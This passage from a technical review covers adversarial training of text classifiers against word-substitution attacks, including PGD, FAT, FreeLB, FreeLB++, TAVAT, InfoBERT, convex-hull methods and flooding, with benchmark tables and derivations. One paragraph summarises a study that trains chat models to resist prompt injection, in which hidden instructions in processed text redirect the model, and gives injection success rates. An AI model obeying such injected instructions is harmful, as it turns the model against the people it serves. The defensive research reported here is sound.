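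A typical perturbation moves each word by much less than that. If PGD spreads a radius of 0.2 evenly over a review of 268 words, the average length in IMDB, each word's vector moves by 0.2/√268, or about 0.012. The comparison is rough, since larger models have different embeddings, and PGD may move some words much further than others. But even a vector that moves far enough to reach another word's vector must move in exactly the right direction to match it.

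With enough steps, a perturbed embedding can end up closer to a different token than to its original one. *SemRoDe* (2024) reports that this happens with FreeLB++, that the new token may not be a synonym, and that training is less effective when this happens often.

One objection to training on embeddings is that it prepares a model for the wrong attack, since real attackers swap whole words. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) notes that researchers have blamed this mismatch for the limited success of embedding methods. Some have responded by confining the perturbation to the region between a word's synonyms. Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, found that altering the input text gave better robustness, while perturbing embeddings gave better generalisation.

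Recent work on chat models also supports the objection. *SecPO* (2026) trains them to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model has to process. The paper tests six ways of adding embedding perturbations when training Llama 3.1 8B. Injections then succeeded between 2.2% and 7.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% after training on a fixed set of text attacks. The rest of the paper's experiments use text attacks, partly because real attackers can only supply text.

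Zhu and colleagues disagree, arguing that an adversary that can move embeddings freely is strictly stronger than one limited to real words, because it can make changes that no text could produce. That is true only if the radius is also large enough to include the word substitutions. At a radius of 0.01, PGD could not turn any BERT-tiny token into another, but an attacker who edits the text can do so easily.

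A better argument for embedding training is that it smooths the model. For a small radius, the worst-case loss is approximately

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(X+\delta) \approx L(X) + \epsilon\,\|\nabla_X L(X)\|$$

Training on the worst case therefore penalises a steep gradient around each text. Swapping one word for another moves the input by the difference between their embeddings and changes the loss by at most roughly the steepness times that distance. A flatter loss limits the effect of every substitution, including those that training never generated. In the two-dimensional example, the approximation gives a worst-case loss of 0.41 when the true value is 0.52, so it is already inaccurate at that radius. Experiments are needed to determine whether the smoothing extends far enough to cover real synonyms.

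Miyato and colleagues found that adversarial training also rearranges the embeddings. In their ordinary model, "bad" was the third-nearest neighbour of "good", because the two words appear in similar sentences, but after adversarial training it was the nineteenth. The training pushes the words apart because the model would have to give both the same label if a small shift could turn "good" into "bad".

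### The cost of extra steps

Plain fine-tuning makes one forward and one backward pass for each batch. PGD makes *K* pairs of passes to build the perturbation and one more to update the weights, so five steps take about six times as much computation as plain fine-tuning, and ten steps about eleven times. The embeddings are at the bottom of the network, so every backward pass has to go through all the layers. The steps also have to run one after another, because each starts where the last one ended. With ten steps, one epoch of training BERT on IMDB took about two hours on a single graphics card.

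Researchers often limit the number of epochs to save time, but this may stop training before the model has become robust.

### Fast Adversarial Training

Yang, Liu and He (2024), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks*, proposed using the same compute for fewer steps per example and more epochs. They published an extended version, *Synonym-unaware Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks*, in 2025. They based their method, FAT, on two measurements, each made on 1,000 IMDB test reviews.

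One-step and multi-step perturbations of the same review had the same sign in over 90% of their dimensions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This held whether the model had gone through plain fine-tuning or PGD training. Between successive epochs of FAT, the signs of the perturbations for the same review matched in 77% to 97% of dimensions. Signs are a coarse measure because they ignore how large each number is, but these results suggest that much of PGD's computation is repetitive.

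FAT therefore takes a single step and starts it from the previous epoch's result:

$$\delta_0 = \frac{U(0,\epsilon_0)\odot \mathrm{sign}(\delta')}{\sqrt{nd}}, \qquad \delta = \delta_0 + \epsilon\,\frac{g(\delta_0)}{\|g(\delta_0)\|}$$

Here δ′ is the perturbation of the same text in the previous epoch, *U*(0, ε₀) is a grid of random numbers between 0 and ε₀, and ⊙ multiplies the grids entry by entry. The starting perturbation is still random in size, but its direction comes from the earlier one. Yang and colleagues compare this to momentum and argue that it stabilises the search. They set ε₀ to 0.05 and ε to 0.2 and do not project. The method has to store a sign for every number in every training text's embeddings, which is roughly 5 billion signs for IMDB. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) describes an earlier image method that also started from past perturbations.

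FAT needs two forward-backward passes per batch, while five-step PGD needs six. Thirty epochs of FAT therefore take about as much compute as ten epochs of PGD. The table gives BERT's percentage accuracy under TextFooler after training for these numbers of epochs. Plain fine-tuning ran for ten epochs.

| Dataset | Plain fine-tuning | PGD, 5 steps, 10 epochs | FAT with a random start, 30 epochs | FAT, 30 epochs |
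|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 24.5 | 26.3 | 67.3 | 70.8 |
| AG News | 20.5 | 37.2 | 60.8 | 62.3 |
| QNLI | 5.3 | 28.1 | 44.8 | 48.3 |
| DBPedia | 19.0 | 66.5 | 90.8 | 92.0 |

Clean accuracy stayed within half a point of plain fine-tuning on all four datasets. Under BERT-Attack on IMDB, FAT scored 55.1% and PGD scored 21.3%. On RoBERTa, FAT reached 74.4% under TextFooler on IMDB and PGD reached 49.4%. FAT also raised accuracy on IMDB from 0.4% to 46.8% under GBDA, an attack that uses the model's own gradients. It did little against MAYA, which rephrases whole sentences as well as swapping words, and accuracy rose only from 4.3% to 8.8%.

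Yang and colleagues give two reasons for the advantage over PGD: the extra steps add little, and skipping them leaves time for more epochs. They argue that clean accuracy levels off after a few epochs, while robustness keeps improving for much longer.

Yang and colleagues' own results suggest that the extra epochs matter most. After ten epochs, FAT scored 37.8% on IMDB, 37.1% on AG News and 29.1% on QNLI. On the last two datasets, PGD scored almost exactly the same after ten epochs, with three times the computation. Nearly all of FAT's lead on those datasets appeared between the tenth epoch and the thirtieth. When they also trained PGD for thirty epochs on IMDB, it scored slightly above FAT with a random start and slightly below full FAT, which puts it between 67% and 71%. The PGD score of 26.3% in the table therefore comes from a model whose robustness was still improving.

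The FAT results are good evidence that one step can replace five with a fraction of the computation, but not that PGD produces weak models. The gap is also less certain because Yang and colleagues copied the plain and PGD scores for BERT on IMDB, AG News and QNLI from the *Flooding-X* paper. Plain fine-tuning also stopped at ten epochs, so we can't tell how much thirty epochs would have helped without perturbations. FAT still leads PGD by about 25 points in the DBPedia and RoBERTa comparisons, for which they ran the baselines themselves.

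Reusing old perturbations gives a smaller and less consistent gain. It added 1.2 to 3.5 points under TextFooler with BERT, but on AG News, FAT did slightly better with a random start under BERT-Attack and TextBugger.

The 2024 version also tested whether every epoch needs new perturbations. Refreshing them every second epoch cut computation by a quarter and lowered accuracy under TextFooler on IMDB from 70.8% to 68.8%. Refreshing them every third epoch cut computation by a third and lowered accuracy to 64.0%. On AG News, accuracy fell by about 2 points in both cases.

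FAT did not collapse the way single-step training can on images. Robustness on IMDB fell slightly after the thirtieth epoch, which Yang and colleagues attribute to overfitting as the perturbations became too similar. The small radius may explain why robustness did not fall further. Clean accuracy was almost constant for radii from 0.1 to 0.4, and robustness peaked at 0.2. Larger radii reduced both, as expected if a single straight step is reliable only close to the original text.

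## Refinements of embedding perturbation

Researchers have changed most parts of PGD: which gradients update the weights, how far the search goes, how it divides the perturbation among words and which region it covers. Zhu and colleagues designed FreeLB to raise accuracy on ordinary text. TAVAT had the same purpose, and other researchers later tested both methods as defences. FreeLB++, InfoBERT, ASCC and Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble were designed for robustness from the start.

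### FreeLB: averaging over the search

Each backward pass in PGD's search produces the gradient with respect to the embeddings, and the same pass can produce the gradient with respect to the weights at almost no extra cost. PGD makes no use of the weight gradients until the search is over. FreeAT, an earlier method for images, updates the weights after every search step, but each new perturbation then depends on a gradient from slightly outdated weights. FreeLB, short for "free large-batch", keeps the weights fixed during the search, averages the weight gradients from all the steps and updates once. In pseudocode, with learning rate τ:

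```
for each batch (X, y):
    δ ← small random numbers
    G ← 0
    repeat K times:
        run the model on X + δ and compute the loss
        G ← G + (gradient of the loss with respect to θ) / K
        g ← gradient of the loss with respect to δ
        δ ← Π(δ + α g / ‖g‖)
    θ ← θ − τ G
```

This approximately solves

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\max_{\delta_t\in I_t} L\big(f_\theta(X+\delta_t),\,y\big)\right]$$

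The region *I*ₜ contains the perturbations that have norm at most ε and lie within α*t* of the random start. With three steps, FreeLB trains the model on the random starting point, the point after one step and the point after two, as if the batch were three times as large. PGD trains only on the end point. For *K* steps, FreeLB needs *K* pairs of forward and backward passes, one fewer than PGD. Zhu and colleagues used two or three steps, so training took roughly two to three times the computation of plain fine-tuning.

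Dropout normally switches off different parts of the network at each step of the search, so each step attacks a slightly different model. Zhu and colleagues instead keep the same parts switched off throughout a search. On RTE, a small dataset for testing whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, plain RoBERTa-large scored 85.6%, FreeLB with changing dropout 87.1% and FreeLB with fixed dropout 88.1%. These are medians over five seeds with standard deviations of 1.2 to 1.7 points, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

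The main test was GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tasks. FreeLB raised BERT-base's overall test score from 78.3 to 79.4. RoBERTa-large went from 88.5 to 88.8, but the second score comes from an ensemble of seven models per task. On validation data, the gains were largest on small datasets. RoBERTa-large's score on CoLA, a grammar-judgement task with 8,500 training examples, rose from 67.6 to 71.1. On MNLI, which has 393,000 examples, it rose only from 90.2 to 90.6.

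FreeLB requires no assumptions about how an attacker picks words. Zhu and colleagues did not attack their models with altered text, and their only evidence on robustness concerns the embedding space.

### How far the loss rises near a text

To get that evidence, they ran a 2,000-step PGD search around each validation text and recorded the largest increase in loss. They kept only texts that every model classified correctly, and chose a radius for each text small enough that a reference model made no mistakes inside it. The table gives the median increase for RoBERTa-large, in ten-thousandths, with the FreeLB model as the reference.

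| Training | RTE | CoLA | MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5.1 | 6.1 | 102 |
| PGD | 4.7 | 128.2 | 57 |
| FreeLB | 3.0 | 1.4 | 36 |

FreeLB had the smallest median increase in loss on all three tasks, and the order stayed the same when the PGD model set the radius. But these median increases are far too small to change a prediction. With two classes, the label flips only when the loss exceeds 0.69, and plain RoBERTa's median increase on RTE was 0.0005. The standard deviation on RTE was about 1.5, so a few texts had very large increases. An attacker succeeds on those texts, and the median gives almost no information about them. The high PGD figure on CoLA may also partly reflect low confidence, since that model's median loss on unaltered texts was 0.044, compared with 0.0005 for the plain model.

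### FreeLB++: a longer search

Li, Xu and colleagues turned FreeLB into a defence by removing the projection, as they did in their PGD experiments, and taking more steps (30 on AG News and 10 on IMDB). Clean accuracy peaked at 5 steps, while accuracy under attack peaked at 30.

Their experiments with the radius also allow a comparison between FreeLB and PGD. The table gives BERT's accuracy under attack on AG News, in percent.

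| Radius ε | PGD, TextFooler | FreeLB, TextFooler | PGD, BERT-Attack | FreeLB, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 21.8 | 30.5 | 31.5 | 43.6 |
| 0.1 | 43.6 | 36.1 | 45.1 | 40.0 |
| No projection | 45.2 | 45.8 | 45.3 | 42.5 |

FreeLB is much more robust than PGD at the smallest radius but less robust at 0.1. Without projection, the two are level under TextFooler, and PGD is slightly more robust under BERT-Attack. Averaging gradients over the search therefore adds little robustness once the search can go far enough. A larger radius also doesn't make FreeLB more robust to BERT-Attack.

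Li, Xu and colleagues cite FreeLB as an example of work that used a radius of 0.01. Zhu and colleagues' published settings for RoBERTa-large use that radius for only one GLUE task, and radii between 0.15 and 0.6 for the other eight. In the benchmark's main results, ordinary FreeLB kept 31.6% accuracy under TextFooler on AG News, close to the 30.5% in the table for a radius of 0.01. The benchmark may therefore have tested a weaker FreeLB than the one that did well on GLUE.

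### The benchmark and the 13.6-point gain

The benchmark compared eleven defences, including FreeLB++, all on BERT. To choose the limits on synonyms and changed words, Li, Xu and colleagues ran five attacks: TextFooler, TextBugger, BERT-Attack, PWWS and DeepWordBug, which introduces typing errors. They used the first three to compare the defences.

FreeLB++ had 51.5% accuracy on AG News under the TextFooler attack. The reported gain of 13.6 points is over RanMASK, a defence that averages predictions over randomly masked copies of the input, which had 37.9%. Training on TextFooler-style adversarial examples came closest to FreeLB++, at 38.6%, but it requires knowing the attack in advance. Clean accuracy was 95.1% for FreeLB++ and 94.5% for plain BERT.

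The gain from FreeLB++ depends on the attack. Under BERT-Attack on AG News, its accuracy was 41.8%, lower than ordinary FreeLB (43.9%) and RanMASK (49.5%). On IMDB, it had the highest accuracy under all three attacks, though its lead under BERT-Attack was only 1.4 points.

The way a defence combines predictions also affects its measured accuracy. RanMASK and SAFER classify many altered copies of a text, and the benchmark averaged the class scores of these copies. With voting instead of averaging, SAFER's accuracy under TextFooler on AG News rose from 31.8% to 78.6%, far above that of FreeLB++. Li, Xu and colleagues excluded voting from the main comparison because they argue that it mainly hides the small changes in confidence that guide the attack. The exclusion seems fair, because an attack designed for voting might do much better.

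The comparison also favours FreeLB++ because Li, Xu and colleagues gave it a search that suited these attacks, but took the settings for existing defences from the original papers, some of which had tuned them for clean accuracy. PGD's accuracy under attack was 24.8% in the main results and 45.2% in the experiment without projection, where it could search as far as its steps allowed. Removing projection therefore eliminates most of FreeLB++'s advantage over PGD.

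With thirty steps, FreeLB++ needs thirty pairs of forward and backward passes for every batch, while plain fine-tuning needs one pair. FreeLB++ needs no synonym list and adds no computation when the model classifies new texts.

### A collapse on RoBERTa

In *GenFighter*, Islam, Serra and Jajodia (2024) compared FreeLB++ with their own defence, which paraphrases suspicious inputs before classifying them. They ran the existing defences from published code with its preset settings. FreeLB++ worked on BERT, but with RoBERTa its clean accuracy fell to 33.4% on AG News, where plain fine-tuning reached 94.6%, and to 51.8% on SST-2, barely above the two-class chance level. On IMDB, however, FreeLB++ gave RoBERTa 94.3% clean accuracy, the highest of any method compared.

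Islam and colleagues give no cause and leave the two failed runs out of their comparison. RoBERTa is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In Raman and colleagues' experiments, RoBERTa trained with ten-step FreeLB++ kept 46.9% accuracy on AG News under TextFooler, which is higher than the collapsed model's accuracy on unaltered text. The number of steps is a plausible cause. Without projection, thirty steps can push a text far from its original position, and a distance that suits BERT's embeddings may be too large for RoBERTa's. The preset for IMDB has only ten steps, which would explain why training worked there. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it is a reason to check clean accuracy and retune the number of steps whenever the pretrained model changes.

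Even on BERT, Islam and colleagues found smaller benefits than the original benchmark did. FreeLB++ raised accuracy under TextFooler from 46.7% to 58.2% on AG News and from 8.8% to 22.1% on IMDB. These gains were 11.5 and 13.3 points, compared with 32.4 and 35.0 in the original benchmark. The two groups used different attack software, so the size of the benefit seems to depend heavily on the attack setup.

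### TAVAT: a separate limit for each token

FreeLB limits the size of the perturbation across the whole text and initializes it randomly. Li and Qiu (2020) object to both choices in *TAVAT*. They argue that the limit should account for some words mattering more to the label than others, and that the same word carries similar information in different texts, so the perturbation found for "excellent" in one review should be a useful starting point in the next.

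TAVAT therefore stores one perturbation vector for each token in the vocabulary. For BERT, that is about 30,500 vectors of 768 numbers each, or about 23 million numbers. Training on a batch goes as follows.

1. Look up the stored perturbation ηᵢ for each token, and draw a random perturbation δ for the whole text as in FreeLB.
2. Run the model on *X* + δ + η and compute the gradients. Add the weight gradients to a running average.
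3. Move δ as in FreeLB. For each token, add a gradient step of length α to ηᵢ, then multiply the result by *n*ᵢ = ‖ηᵢ‖ / maxⱼ‖ηⱼ‖, using the lengths from before the step.
4. Shrink η if its overall length exceeds ε.
5. After *K* steps, save each ηᵢ in the store and update the weights.

If one token's perturbation has length 0.2 and another's 0.05, the first keeps its full new value and the second keeps a quarter of its new value. Li and Qiu describe this as allowing larger perturbations for tokens with larger gradients. The formula does so only indirectly, because every token's gradient step has the same length and *n*ᵢ depends on how large the token's perturbation has already become.

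On RTE's validation data, BERT-base scored 63.5% with plain fine-tuning, 70.0% with FreeLB and 74.0% with TAVAT. TAVAT scored 73.0% without the store and 72.5% without the token limits. Its advantage over FreeLB was much smaller on GLUE's hidden test data, where TAVAT scored 71.0% on RTE and FreeLB scored 70.1%. TAVAT was slightly worse than FreeLB on STS-B, which asks how similar two sentences are.

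Li and Qiu found that the stored vectors also help in plain fine-tuning. Adding the vectors learned on RTE to BERT's original embeddings raised the RTE score from 63.5% to 72.0%, and adding vectors learned on the paraphrase dataset MRPC raised it to 69.0%. Much of TAVAT's benefit on ordinary text may therefore come from better starting embeddings.

TAVAT did little to defend BERT in Li and Qiu's own test. Accuracy under TextFooler attack on IMDB rose only from 13.6% to 15.8%, although the attack had to change 17.3% of the words instead of 6.1%. Li, Xu and colleagues later measured a rise from 10.3% to 28.2% on the same dataset, slightly below FreeLB's 29.4%. Much of the difference between the two TAVAT results is probably because Li, Xu and colleagues let the attacker change at most 10% of the words in a review, which blocks attacks that succeed only after many substitutions.

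TAVAT uses as many passes as FreeLB and requires no assumptions about the attacker's word list. It defends less well when the attacker can change more words.

### InfoBERT: limiting what each word reveals

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *InfoBERT*, add two terms to the training objective. Both use mutual information, written *I*(*A*; *B*), which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Training minimises

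$$L \;+\; \beta n\sum_{i} I(x_i;v_i) \;-\; \alpha\sum_{j\in S} I(v_j;z)$$

Here *L* is the ordinary cross-entropy loss, *x*ᵢ is the *i*-th of the text's *n* words, *v*ᵢ is its embedding, *z* is the vector that represents the whole sentence, and *S* is a selected set of words. The weights α and β set the strength of the new terms.

The second term discourages embeddings from carrying more information about the exact word than the task needs. If "good" and "fine" lead to nearly the same features, swapping them changes little. Wang and colleagues compare how much information the embeddings carry about the label in original and attacked texts, and prove an upper limit on the difference. This limit falls as the word-level information falls. The result supports reducing that information but guarantees nothing for a particular text, since the limit includes a constant that remains even when the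 information is zero. Training also reduces a computable estimate of the information rather than its exact value. When each word has one fixed vector, the exact value falls only if different words come to share a vector.

The third term ties the sentence vector to words that are informative but hard to exploit. InfoBERT computes the gradient for each word's embedding once and ranks the words by gradient norm. Words with the largest gradients are easy targets for an attacker, while those with the smallest are often stop words or punctuation. InfoBERT keeps the words in between, such as those from the 50th to the 80th percentile, and trains a small scoring network to distinguish their embeddings from those of the discarded words, given the sentence vector.

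InfoBERT needs only one gradient computation to choose the words, so training took between a third and a half less time than with FreeLB. It can also run on top of FreeLB, but then it no longer saves time. InfoBERT needs no synonym list, although its theory assumes that each substitute word's embedding lies within a fixed distance of the original's.

Wang and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on ordinary sentence pairs and tested it on Adversarial NLI, for which people wrote examples that fooled earlier models. Plain fine-tuning scored 33.2%, FreeLB 34.4% and InfoBERT 36.2%. On reading-comprehension passages with a distracting sentence added, FreeLB raised the F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, from 72.9 to 76.3, and InfoBERT raised it to 78.5.

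The InfoBERT paper's TextFooler experiment is weaker evidence, because it used adversarial examples generated in advance against plain models. On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, plain BERT-large scored 0% on the examples made to fool it. BERT scored 36.7% with InfoBERT, 46.6% with FreeLB, and 50.8% with both. But RoBERTa-large with no defence scored 56.6% on the same examples, so a model can do well on such a test simply by differing from the one the attack targeted.

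When Li, Xu and colleagues attacked each defended BERT directly with TextFooler, InfoBERT scored about the same as FreeLB on AG News (31.8% against 31.6%) but much lower on IMDB (19.2% against 29.4%).

### Staying between the synonyms

ASCC and Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble (DNE) search the convex hull of the embeddings of a word and its synonyms. This hull is the set of all weighted averages of those embeddings, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. PGD instead searches a ball around the original embeddings, and most of that ball lies in directions that lead to no synonym.

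Suppose that embeddings have two dimensions, with "good" at (0, 0), "fine" at (0.4, 0) and "great" at (0, 0.3). The hull is the triangle between them. Weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give the point

0.5 × (0, 0) + 0.3 × (0.4, 0) + 0.2 × (0, 0.3) = (0.12, 0.06).

A ball around "good" must have a radius of 0.4 to reach "fine", so its area is 0.50, compared with 0.06 for the triangle. If "bad" is at (−0.2, −0.1), it lies inside the ball but outside the triangle, so a search in the ball could teach the model to give "good" and "bad" the same label.

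In *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021) projected real word vectors onto two dimensions to compare the hull of a word's substitutes with simpler shapes. On average, the hull covered 8.4% of the area of the smallest ball containing all the substitutes and 29.2% of the area of the smallest axis-aligned box. Checking every combination of substitutes would be infeasible, since an average IMDB review has about 6¹⁰⁸ combinations.

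**ASCC** (Adversarial Sparse Convex Combination) searches the hull by giving each synonym an unconstrained number. The softmax function turns these numbers into weights, so the weighted average of the synonyms' embeddings always stays inside the hull and needs no projection. In the example, three zeros give equal weights and the point (0.13, 0.10). If the search raises the number for "fine" to 2, the weights for "good", "fine" and "great" become 0.11, 0.79 and 0.11, and the point moves to (0.31, 0.03), close to "fine".

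Most points in the hull still match no word, so ASCC penalises the adversary for spreading its weights. The penalty is the entropy of the weights, which is highest when they are equal and zero when one synonym has all the weight. In the example, it falls from 1.10 to 0.67. The search maximises

$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid X)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid \hat X)\big) \;-\; \alpha\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H(w_i)$$

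where *X̂* is the perturbed text, *w*ᵢ is the list of weights for word *i*, *H* is their entropy and KL measures how far the prediction on the perturbed text is from the original prediction. Training then minimises the ordinary loss plus the KL term. With a convolutional network on IMDB, the entropy penalty raised accuracy under the PWWS attack from 61.6% to 75.7%.

The gradient reaches the embeddings of all the synonyms, so training adjusts them together. Dong, Ji and colleagues froze the resulting word vectors and used them in a recurrent network with otherwise plain training. Accuracy under the Genetic attack rose from 7.9% to 73.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 88.5% to 84.1%.

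On BERT, the full ASCC method raised accuracy under the Genetic attack on IMDB from 16.4% to 70.2%, but lowered clean accuracy from 92.2% to 77.5%. ASCC also takes ten search steps per batch, so training takes at least as much computation as ten-step PGD.

**DNE**, introduced in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2020), starts from a random point in the hull, which is a weighted average of the synonyms' embeddings. It draws the weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random positive numbers that sum to 1. One setting controls whether the draws fall near a single word or near the average of all the synonyms. Several gradient steps then adjust the weights to raise the loss, and the model trains on the points from every step.

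At test time, DNE classifies 16 random versions of the input and averages the results, giving confident predictions more weight. If an attacker has already replaced "good" with "fine", the random versions use synonyms of "fine", some of which are not synonyms of "good". Zhou and colleagues therefore train on a larger hull that also includes the synonyms of each synonym, with lower weights. The larger hull mattered more than any other component. On IMDB, accuracy under the Genetic attack was 75.4% with it and 30.4% without it. Removing the gradient steps lowered accuracy by 34.6 points, and using one random version at test time instead of 16 lowered it by 9.4.

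DNE loses less clean accuracy than ASCC. With BERT on SNLI, DNE raised accuracy under the Genetic attack from 19.9% to 61.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 90.5% to 89.3%. But every prediction takes 16 passes through the model, and Li, Xu and colleagues used 100 passes for each AG News text.

### When the attacker has a different word list

Both hull methods need a synonym list for training, and both original evaluations gave the defender the attacker's list. Li, Xu and colleagues tested what happens when the lists differ. The attacker's list came from word vectors tuned to bring synonyms together, and the defender's came from ordinary GloVe vectors. About 70% of the defender's words were still in the attacker's vocabulary, and for those words, the attacker's list contained 73% of the defender's synonyms. The table gives BERT's accuracy on AG News under TextFooler, in percent.

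| Defence | Same list as the attacker | Different list |
|---|---|---|
| DNE | 44.9 | 28.7 |
| ASCC | 39.0 | 28.2 |

With different lists, both methods did worse than ordinary FreeLB, which uses no list and kept 31.6%. Confining the search to a small region makes training more precise but leaves the model less protected against substitutes outside that region. DNE's larger hull did not solve the problem. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* also points out that defenders usually don't know which substitutions an attacker will try. The hull methods suit cases where the defender can list the likely substitutions in advance, such as a filter that has to recognise a known set of code words.

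## How flooding works

PGD, FreeLB and the convex-hull methods train a model on perturbed inputs. Flooding uses only the original training texts and changes the loss once the model fits them well, so it needs no adversary or synonym list. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2020) proposed it in *Do We Need Zero Training Loss After Achieving Zero Training Error?* to improve performance on ordinary test data. Liu and colleagues later used it as the basis for Flooding-X, a defence against word substitution.

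### The objective

Let *J* be the average loss over a batch and *b* the flood level, a small positive number that the researcher picks before training. Flooding replaces *J* with

$$\tilde J(\theta) = |J(\theta) - b| + b$$

When *J* is above *b*, the flooded loss equals *J*. When *J* is below *b*, it equals 2*b* − *J*, and its gradient is the ordinary gradient with the sign reversed, so the training step raises the loss on the batch instead of lowering it.

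Take *b* = 0.1. A batch loss of 0.25 becomes 0.15 + 0.1 = 0.25, so training continues as usual. A batch loss of 0.04 becomes 0.06 + 0.1 = 0.16, and the weights move uphill. In PyTorch, a common library for training neural networks, this takes one extra line:

```
loss = criterion(model(inputs), labels)
loss = (loss - b).abs() + b        # the added line
loss.backward()
```

The reversed gradient has the same magnitude as the original, however far the loss has fallen below *b*. Adding *b* at the end keeps the reported loss equal to the ordinary loss when the loss is above the flood level, and doesn't affect the gradient.

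Flooding does nothing until a batch loss first drops below *b*. Like plain fine-tuning, it needs one forward and one backward pass per batch. A cross-entropy of 0.1 corresponds to a probability of *e*^(−0.1), or 0.905, for the correct class, so a model held at that level stays about 90% confident on a typical training text instead of approaching 100%.

### Zero training error and zero training loss

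Training error is the share of training examples that the model misclassifies, while training loss also depends on how confident the model is. In a two-class task, a model that gives the correct class a probability of 0.6 on every example has zero training error but a loss of 0.51. Large networks can reach zero error and then keep lowering the loss for many epochs just by becoming more confident.

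At first the training and test losses both fall, with the training loss falling faster. Later the test loss rises while the training loss keeps falling. Ishida and colleagues argue that this late phase makes the model overconfident and harms its performance on new data. Other ways of limiting overfitting, such as penalising large weights, affect the training loss only indirectly, so they are hard to tune to hold the loss at a chosen value. Flooding sets that value directly, and the weights keep changing after the loss reaches it.

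A small theorem also supports flooding. For a fixed model whose expected loss on new data is at least *b*, the flooded training loss estimates that expected loss at least as well as the ordinary training loss does, measured by mean squared error. For example, if *b* is 0.1, the expected loss is 0.3 and the training sample happens to give a loss of 0.04, the flooded loss is 0.16, which is closer to 0.3. But the theorem assumes a model chosen without looking at the training data, so it does not prove that training with flooding finds a better model.

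Ishida and colleagues originally tested flooding on artificial points in a plane and standard image datasets, choosing *b* with validation data. Flooding generally improved test accuracy. It also produced a "double descent" of the test loss, which rose as usual and then fell a second time while the training loss hovered around *b*.

Holland and Nakatani (2023), in *Soft ascent-descent as a stable and flexible alternative to flooding*, re-created these tests and found a smaller difference in accuracy. Plain training, flooding and two other methods reached comparable accuracy on the image datasets. But flooding reduced the gap between test and training loss from 3.27 to 1.24 on CIFAR-10 and from 7.60 to 3.11 on CIFAR-100, a version with 100 classes. The chosen flood levels averaged 0.05 or less, so the reduction comes almost entirely from lower test loss, not higher training loss. Since accuracy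 hardly changed, the most likely reason is that the model became less confident in its wrong answers. None of these experiments measured robustness to adversarial examples.

### Why a step down and a step up do not cancel

Near the flood level, training alternates between descent and ascent. One might expect the two to cancel out, but the gradient changes between them. Write *g*(θ) for the gradient of *J* and ε for the learning rate (not the perturbation radius, as in PGD). One descent step and one ascent step give

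$$\theta_1 = \theta_0 - \epsilon\, g(\theta_0), \qquad \theta_2 = \theta_1 + \epsilon\, g(\theta_1)$$

Substituting the first into the second gives

$$\theta_2 = \theta_0 - \epsilon\,\big[g(\theta_0) - g(\theta_0 - \epsilon\, g(\theta_0))\big]$$

For a small ε, a Taylor expansion approximates the gradient at the new point as *g* − ε*Hg*, where *H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the slope changes from place to place. The two copies of *g* cancel and leave −ε²*Hg*. The gradient of ‖*g*‖² is 2*Hg*, so

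$$\theta_2 \approx \theta_0 - \frac{\epsilon^2}{2}\,\nabla_\theta \|g(\theta_0)\|^2$$

The pair of steps therefore acts like one descent step on the squared gradient norm, with a step size of ε²/2.

The loss *J* = θ²/2, whose gradient is θ, makes this easy to check. Starting from θ = 1 with a learning rate of 0.1, the descent step gives 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 and the ascent step gives 0.9 + 0.09 = 0.99. The formula gives the same value. The squared gradient norm is θ², whose gradient at θ = 1 is 2, so the result is 1 − 0.005 × 2 = 0.99. The match is exact because the second derivative of this loss is constant.

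Jianlin Su (苏剑林) published this derivation in *Do We Really Need to Reduce Training Set Loss to Zero?* (2020), two years before the Flooding-X paper used it. Su also noticed that the order of the ascent and descent steps doesn't affect the approximation. In the example, ascending first gives 1.1, and descending then gives 1.1 − 0.11 = 0.99.

If the gradient penalty is what makes flooding work, a researcher could dispense with *b* and alternate from the start, with a descent rate ε₁ slightly larger than the ascent rate ε₂. To the same approximation, this minimises

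$$J + \frac{\epsilon_1\epsilon_2}{2(\epsilon_1-\epsilon_2)}\,\|\nabla J\|^2$$

Su tried it briefly and saw slight improvements in some cases, but found that adding the gradient penalty to the loss directly worked better.

*Understanding Gradient Regularization in Deep Learning* (Karakida, Takase and colleagues, 2022) replaces the approximation with an exact statement. When one step takes the loss from below *b* to above it and the next step descends, the two together equal one step on a "forward" finite-difference version of the gradient penalty, which compares the gradient at the current point with the gradient at a nearby point ahead of it. Descent followed by ascent gives the "backward" version, which uses a point behind the current one instead. When the two versions were used as explicit penalties on image classifiers, the forward one generalised better. It is unclear how much this matters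 for flooding, because strictly alternating steps can be paired either way.

They also trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 with *b* = 0.05. The gradient norm began to fall around the tenth epoch, when the loss neared the flood level. The norm ended lower when the initial learning rate was higher, as the theory predicts.

Each pair of steps moves θ only slightly. In the example, the first step moves θ by 0.1, but the pair moves it by only 0.01. In general, the ratio of the pair's net movement to the first step is the learning rate times the curvature. BERT's usual learning rates are a few times 10⁻⁵, so the drift is tiny except in directions where the loss curves very sharply.

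### What mini-batches change

The derivation assumes that both steps use the same loss. Karakida and colleagues' theorem does too, since it covers only training in which every step uses the full dataset. In practice each step uses a new batch. If the model descends on batch A and then ascends on batch B, the result is approximately

$$\theta_2 \approx \theta_0 - \epsilon\,(g_A - g_B) - \epsilon^2 H_B\, g_A$$

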